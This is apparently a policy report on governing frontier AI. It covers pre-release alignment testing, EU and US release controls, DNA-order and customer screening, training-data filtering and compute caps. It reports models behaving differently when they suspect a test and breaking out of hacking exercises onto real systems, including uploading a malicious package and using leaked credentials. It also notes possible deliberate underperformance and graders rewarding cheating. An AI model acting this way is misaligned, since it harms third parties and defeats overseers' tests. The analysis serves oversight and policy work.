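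Apollo's 41% cannot be used directly in this calculation, because a model may notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, or notice the test without writing that down. For these reasons, Apollo could not say how much to discount Astra's results.

Failed tests can mislead too, because a model might do something harmful only after working out, correctly, that the target is fake. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem with Astra. It put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. Clearer instructions to stay off the internet cut this to two in 500. But Astra often raised the possibility of a simulation in its reasoning, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected the model's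 behavior.

AISI also found no sabotage of safety research by Astra. It used an established method, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, and testers also examine whether it can tell the simulation from real use. By the logic above, a regulator should discount this clean result more than the 60 attacks. The regulator should also hesitate to dismiss the attacks on the grounds that the model thought they were harmless, since models have wrongly thought the same about attacks on the real internet.

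### Harm before release

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluation partners. Anthropic regularly runs exercises of this type before releasing a model. The model had to find hidden text on another machine. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

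Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, registering an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploading a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

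Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. In a reconstruction of the episode, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models always first described the environment as simulated, which it was, so their behaviour on a real network remains uncertain.

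A rule that applies only from release would have come too late for the victims. It could also add to the danger, because a stricter release rule means more tests in which testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Government testers have had the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live systems during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

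Regulators could set rules for how tests are run, and these would be easier to write than a pass mark for alignment. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use a new model widely.

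### Does EU law cover the tests?

Europeans are already arguing about whether the EU's AI Act covers this stage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers think this means the Act doesn't cover the break-ins.

Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The models did act on real systems, but the Act defines that phrase as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which poorly describes an exercise that reached the internet by mistake. The Commission may have a better argument once a tested model goes on sale, because the developer must then assess and reduce its systemic risks, and a break-in during testing is plainly relevant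 to those risks. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

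### The American withdrawal of June 2026

The United States set up a voluntary review and, ten days later, forced two models offline. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Its test concerns hacking, so a model could clear it without anyone examining its alignment.

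On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations.

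The Fable 5 shutdown shows that a government can stop a model within hours if the developer runs it on its own servers. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the order. Resolving the matter took 19 days. Such an order would do much less against a model whose weights are public, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released the day after the shutdown.

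The legal basis was weak. Just Security had argued that month that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system without a statute behind it. The Commerce Department instead relied on existing export-control law, which the United States had never before applied to an AI model. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the department reportedly invoked rules on military-intelligence uses, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. The Atlantic Council objects that export controls normally target defined uses, such as building a weapon, whereas this order cut off an entire service for a whole class of people. Any permanent system would also have to deal with free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing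 scheme include First Amendment protections either way.

The technical case was disputed, and outsiders cannot settle it because the government never published its evidence. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and revealed nothing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could not also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

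Either way, the dispute was about misuse. Anthropic disclosed Mythos 5's break-in through PyPI on July 30, four weeks after the government had lifted the controls, so this more alarming evidence about the model's alignment played no part in the decisions to withdraw it and to allow it back.

### Is this licensing?

Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

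Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government decides the standard, the early users and the release date, and other companies can see from the treatment of Anthropic what may happen if they refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out in October that the finished framework was still unpublished, so the public could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it.

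Conner is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but "licensing" may be too generous a word for the arrangement, because an applicant for a licence can normally find out what it has to do. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process, with published thresholds and deadlines, from a mere reservation of discretion. The American system looks more like discretion. De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. She argues that the process can be fair even if the tests are secret, because the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

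### Who has to prove what?

Tests can show danger much better than they can show safety, so a release decision depends heavily on who carries the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective. If OpenAI had needed to show that Astra was aligned, Apollo's conclusion would have been a strong reason to refuse approval. The same standard might block every frontier model, because no developer can yet prove that its model is aligned.

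Anthropic proposed nearly the opposite in a confidential bill it was circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The FRONTIER Act sets a similar standard for suspending a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could act without first persuading a judge.

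Anthropic's draft addresses its complaint about June. Under the draft, a court would have demanded the technical evidence that the letter left out, and the Fable 5 order would probably have failed. But Astra would also have passed easily, because neither 60 attacks in a simulation nor Apollo's inability to reach a verdict shows that a catastrophe is imminent. Even Mythos 5's real break-in might not have met that standard. If a misaligned model behaved well in tests, the government would have no evidence to bring to court.

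Legislators could avoid part of this problem by basing legal duties on the results of capability tests. Once a test shows that a model can break into well-defended systems, the law could require isolation during development, live monitoring and limits on who may use it, even if no one has shown that the model is misaligned. OpenAI's framework already required similar safeguards for Astra, even for use inside the company.

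## What can screening of gene orders, customers and training data prevent?

Screening, which includes limiting who may use a dangerous ability, works best at a chokepoint, a step that a dangerous activity cannot easily avoid and where somebody can refuse. Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to obtain its DNA, often from a commercial supplier, and someone who wants help from a leading AI model usually has to get it from the company that runs the model. Developers also choose which data they train on. A government could require checks at all three points, but the rules for DNA are the most developed.

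### How a supplier checks a DNA order

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) describes two checks on these orders. The supplier establishes who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate need, and software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the order matches, the supplier can reject it, ask for more information or refer it to the authorities. The supplier can also fill the order, because a vaccine laboratory may need that material.

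According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, British guidance from October 2024 asks customers to declare sequences of concern in advance and explain their use. Suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months.

DNA suppliers began these checks themselves. In 2006, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not adequately vetted the purchase (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). A consortium of suppliers later agreed on common screening standards, but for decades no government enforced them.

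### What the rules require and whom they cover

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a White House policy issued on November 5, 2026, will require recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test suppliers, who until now have largely vouched for themselves. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

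The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warns that the policy applies only to new machines, Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

The larger gap is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening that its competitors skip. Two bipartisan bills in Congress address this. The Senate version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's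 *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

Europe has no binding screening rule yet, and the British guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

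Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe analysis that favours mandatory rules over voluntary ones. It estimates that EU-wide regulation would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every euro spent, compared with €193 million a year for voluntary measures. The gap between the two is more informative than either total, because both totals depend on how likely the modellers assumed an attack to be.

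Estimates of current screening are rough. Mehta and Hopkins write that major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024 but that smaller ones did so inconsistently. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to follow American rules, so Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would take a rule covering the whole American market, which the November policy does not do. China has no national rule, although its large supplier BGI attests that it screens orders under the industry's standards.

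The biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which implies that a smaller share do so today. Meeting that target would not give an 80% chance of stopping an attacker, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) therefore also calls for enough secrecy that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Transparency rules for AI developers depend on publication, but publishing every supplier's test results would help attackers find the suppliers with weak screening.

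### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

Software that looks for known threats may miss a new protein designed by AI. Microsoft researchers and a collaborator tested this in 2023 with AI-designed versions of a known toxin. Virtually all of them passed screening at four DNA synthesis companies, according to The Tech (2025).

A larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), found that thousands of AI-designed variants escaped detection before developers updated the screening software. After the update, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. That figure excludes the less dangerous designs, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2023 result. The designs were also computer predictions, and nobody knows how well the proteins would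 work, so some of the sequences the tools missed may be harmless.

The update was a success for screening, and it came from cooperation between researchers and industry rather than from a legal order. But it has to be repeated. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that AI agents had become so capable that many current screening protocols were inadequate without further patches, and that techniques for assembling DNA had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust. Koonin goes further and argues that AI is narrowing the chokepoint that made biological weapons partly governable.

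A law with a fixed list of forbidden sequences would soon be out of date. The American policy avoids this by having NIST maintain both the list and the method for deciding what belongs on it. NIST's duties depend on available funding, however. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but told *Science* that the money was uncertain.

### Checking customers

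A cloud company rents out computers over the internet. An identity check would require it to establish who a customer is before renting out large numbers of AI chips, much as a bank identifies an account holder. The company could then turn away people under sanctions and give investigators a name if something went wrong. Without such checks, Koonin writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined actor. The check doesn't show what the customer is using the computers for, and it misses anyone who owns their chips, whom hardware tracking would have to cover.

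AI companies can screen their users in the same way. The June 2026 shutdown shows why a government might want them to, because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to the public with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

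Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that flag risky requests. They block work such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, and most biology research, and a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. An anonymous user therefore faces both a refusal and some risk of discovery. As an exception to the vetting, Claude's enterprise customers can use Mythos through a code-scanning product without joining the cybersecurity programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

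Open-weight models undo much of this control, because people can run them on their own machines, where no company checks the request or asks who is making it. If an open-weight model can do what Mythos does, withholding Mythos no longer keeps that ability from an attacker. Vetted access therefore delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open-weight models weaken DNA screening less, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model helped design the sequence.

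### False alarms

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company receives a million requests, 10 of them from people planning an attack. If its screen catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 9 malicious requests and about 10,000 others.

| Invented example | Malicious | Legitimate | Malicious share |
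|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the first screen | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Still flagged after a check of the customer | 8 | about 100 | about 1 in 14 |

If the company refuses every request the first screen flags, it turns away about 10,000 legitimate customers to stop nine attackers. If an employee instead spends an hour reviewing each flagged request, the work takes about 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. Making the software less sensitive would flag fewer legitimate customers but might let more attackers through.

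In the last row, a second check clears 99% of the legitimate customers whom the software flagged, but also wrongly clears one of the nine attackers. That leaves about 108 cases, few enough for staff to investigate properly. This only works if the second check uses different information from the first. A criminal with a convincing laboratory address would pass an identity check however many times the company repeated it.

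Anthropic faced this trade-off when it launched Fable 5 in June. It set the safeguards conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Most of the people affected were probably doing legitimate work, since even 1% of sessions would far exceed any plausible number of attackers.

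*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks alone can't show this, because a screen that missed more attacks would also block less. To check this, a regulator would need to know how many known dangerous requests each version stops.

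### Screening training data

Developers can screen training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or to keep the model from learning bad behaviour. Screening out knowledge guards against misuse, because a model that was not trained on detailed material about dangerous pathogens is less useful to someone who wants to make a weapon. In a project listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers have also tried to confine such knowledge to one part of a model so that developers can remove it after training. Unlike customer checks, either approach could still help after a developer publishes the weights, at least until someone trains the knowledge back in.

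Screening training data for its effect on a model's behaviour is harder, because narrow examples can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. Earlier researchers trained GPT-4o on deliberately insecure computer code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found this effect, known as emergent misalignment, under various training conditions. A reviewer might notice that the code was insecure, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

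A law could require developers to remove material on listed subjects from their training data, and an inspector with access to the data could check that they had. If the law instead required them to remove everything that might misalign a model, the inspector would have no such list to check against. Some misalignment may also come from sources other than the data. Bengio suspects, for example, that OpenAI's graders rewarded cheating, which even a perfect filter on the training text would not have corrected.

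### Misuse and misalignment

Screening gene orders and customers makes it harder for people with bad intentions to get something they need, but it does little about a model whose own aims are wrong. With Fable and Mythos, for example, vetting determines which customers get the version with fewer blocks, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Both 5.2 versions also flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. If the model did misbehave, the vetted customers might be more exposed than the public, because they use the version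 with fewer safeguards.

Gene screening could still stop a misaligned model from obtaining a dangerous sequence, since a supplier can refuse the order whether a person or a model placed it. That would close only one route to one kind of harm. Customer identity checks would not have prevented OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from breaking into outside systems during tests, because the people who set those tests would have passed them.

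## Does a limit on training compute limit what a model can do?

Screening and release rules mostly deal with models that are already trained. A government could act earlier by limiting the compute used for training. AI chips sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power, so officials can count them, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. A small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A handful of suppliers provide the memory and the lithography machines. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although a few are enough to run it.

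In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide ban on training runs above a fixed size. They call compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". They prefer it to capability tests as the main trigger because tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, while a compute limit applies before any dangerous ability appears.

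A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins, such as a duty to publish a safety framework. A compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed. The figures in European and American law are all thresholds. If a threshold is set somewhat too low or too high, a few companies do unnecessary paperwork or avoid a duty they should have. A cap is meant to keep a capability out of reach, which is harder than triggering a legal duty.

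### Counting a training run

Developers usually estimate the compute for training a language model as

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. A model with a trillion active parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about 10²⁶. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so their total parameter count would give too high a figure.

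A second method calculates training compute from the hardware used. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies both methods under the EU's accounting rules. In one stage of training, 16 chips each ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of their peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The report's total across all stages for the largest model is about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU's main threshold.

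If the two methods disagree widely, something is wrong with the inputs. But a regulator needs reliable inputs to make the comparison, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves.

### The thresholds and the models above them

The EU has two thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). The duties on systemic risk apply above the higher threshold, 10²⁵. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and New York's RAISE Act all use 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, also used 10²⁶ for its reporting duty.

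In a list that runs to mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

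Only a projection is available for the number of models now above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's drafters expected only 5 to 15 providers to face the strictest duties, which are in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The same site cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years.

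### How quickly the requirement falls

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so the compute needed for a given capability declines. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶/rᵗ FLOP after t years. If r is 3, a model with the same abilities would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, well below the American thresholds.

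The value of r is very uncertain. The newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), pools four earlier ones and gets about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. If r is 2.5, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. It would take 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the low end of the range for r and 1.8 × 10²⁴ at the high end.

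Tadepalli was mainly interested in the cost of running a finished model, but the effect of a training cap depends on how much compute it takes to train one. Anson Ho's estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is more relevant here. Counting all stages of training, Ho estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP might then take 10²⁴ two years later, with a range from 4 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because developers seldom disclose their training compute and partly because benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show long trends.

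Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and the model's size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data, and estimates a factor of about 1.6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and estimates about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, about 60. It measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. That is close to what a regulator would want to know about a dangerous ability that one company already has, but the estimate depends on subjective weights for different capability levels.

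| Estimate | Yearly factor r | FLOP needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| Worked example | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10 | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

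The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally at every size of training run, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. A developer held below a cap would then gain less from new methods than the historical rate suggests.

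Researchers at the University of Chicago likewise found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This evidence favours caps, but Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP or less and extrapolated to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a lasting constraint on compute might lead researchers to develop methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past rates may therefore overstate progress in the first years of a cap and be a poor guide to later ones.

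### What a count of pre-training leaves out

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which developers reward a model's successful attempts at tasks, can make a model much more capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, though Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Epoch also found that on some benchmarks the move to reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning, was as big an improvement as the Transformer.

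If N and D describe only pre-training, 6ND leaves out all of this work. The EU's threshold refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, so a complete count would include this work as well. Even then, two models with the same total could have very different abilities, depending on how their developers divided the compute between the stages.

Using more compute at inference can make a model more capable without changing its weights. A model with a trillion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹² operations for each token it writes. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering, the answer takes 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a thousand attempts at the same problem take 10²⁰. None of this counts toward the training total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ because the model does more work at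 inference. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and the British code of practice do not address inference. Barnett's partial answer is that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a lot of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters, which a regime for monitoring training would already cover.

Distillation means training a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. A cap that applied to every developer would also limit future teachers, but developers could still distill from models trained before the cap, some of which have public weights.

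### Thresholds as a first filter

Many of these errors are tolerable if regulators use a threshold to decide which developers to look at first. Compute still correlates with benchmark performance, and a company can work out before training whether it will be covered. Ansari criticizes relying on training compute alone but still considers thresholds useful for picking out models that might be highly capable. Regulators can then use tests and reports to find out more about each one.

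That defence works for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, but less well for a cap, because nobody examines the models that stay below it. Either way, legislators can change the number or add other criteria.

### Should the number rise or fall?

European governments have argued mainly for raising the threshold. The strictest duties are meant for the most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold that kept pace with them would rise from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ in two years. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Bengio and other experts also supported revising it.

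The Commission can do this without new legislation, because Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) directs it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April it still had not committed to a change.

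A cap on training compute is meant to keep a particular level of capability out of reach, so it would have to fall as fast as training efficiency improves. A government could reasonably want both this falling cap and a rising compute threshold for disclosure.

Proposed caps on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four published proposals with strict limits: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues), and two at 10²⁷. Dozens of existing models used more compute than the lowest cap allows, while the highest would have allowed a larger training run than Grok-3's.

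Suppose governments agreed on a cap of 10²⁴ operations and lowered it each year to hold capability constant. If r is 10, the cap would reach 10²¹ after three years, which eight Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about four days. With Tadepalli's figure of 2.5, it would take seven and a half years. As the cap falls, smaller and smaller hidden sites could exceed it. Barnett thinks that if algorithmic progress continues, governing AI through compute will probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

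Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel decide how far to lower the cap each time, guided by broad capability tests. When a model matches an earlier one with less compute, the panel would lower the cap accordingly. This relies less on the tests than a search for specific dangers would, but a model that underperformed on purpose could still mislead the panel. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin.

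### Triggers based on capability or company size

A law can also attach duties directly to a model's capabilities, as the EU's AI Act already does. The Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A capability trigger deals with the proxy problem better than any change to the compute threshold, because it applies however the developer produced the capability. But regulators can apply it only once there is a model to test, which is too late if the purpose is to stop the model from being built.

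A threshold could also apply to the company rather than the model, as SB 53's revenue test partly does. A legislature could instead use a developer's total spending on AI research or its total compute, which would include reinforcement learning, distillation and experiments that never became products. This makes sense for duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting weights or whistleblowers. But it would miss a small company that used efficient methods to build a dangerous model, and it would miss more such companies as efficiency improved.

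### Slowing the research itself

All these repairs are attempts to adjust to efficiency gains after they happen. Barnett argues that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict some of the research behind those gains too.

Tadepalli offers an economic argument for targeting efficiency. In his model, AI progress can speed itself up without more chips or human researchers only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and the compute needed for each automated task falls quickly enough. The second condition is more doubtful. His central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the process. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this is not a probability forecast.

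Tadepalli concludes that a cap on efficiency progress would prevent such an explosion in the model, and that at the central estimate the cap would need to reduce the returns to research by only about 6%. That figure shouldn't guide policy by itself, because plausible estimates of those returns range from less than half the critical value to two and a half times it. The model also omits the compute that researchers need for experiments, and Tadepalli does not explain how a government would enforce the cap.

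In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June paper from MIRI, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check whether other countries were obeying a ban on such research. He deliberately leaves open which research to ban. This is a serious gap, because inspectors cannot look for breaches until the banned research is defined. He acknowledges that improvements in training data would be especially hard to classify.

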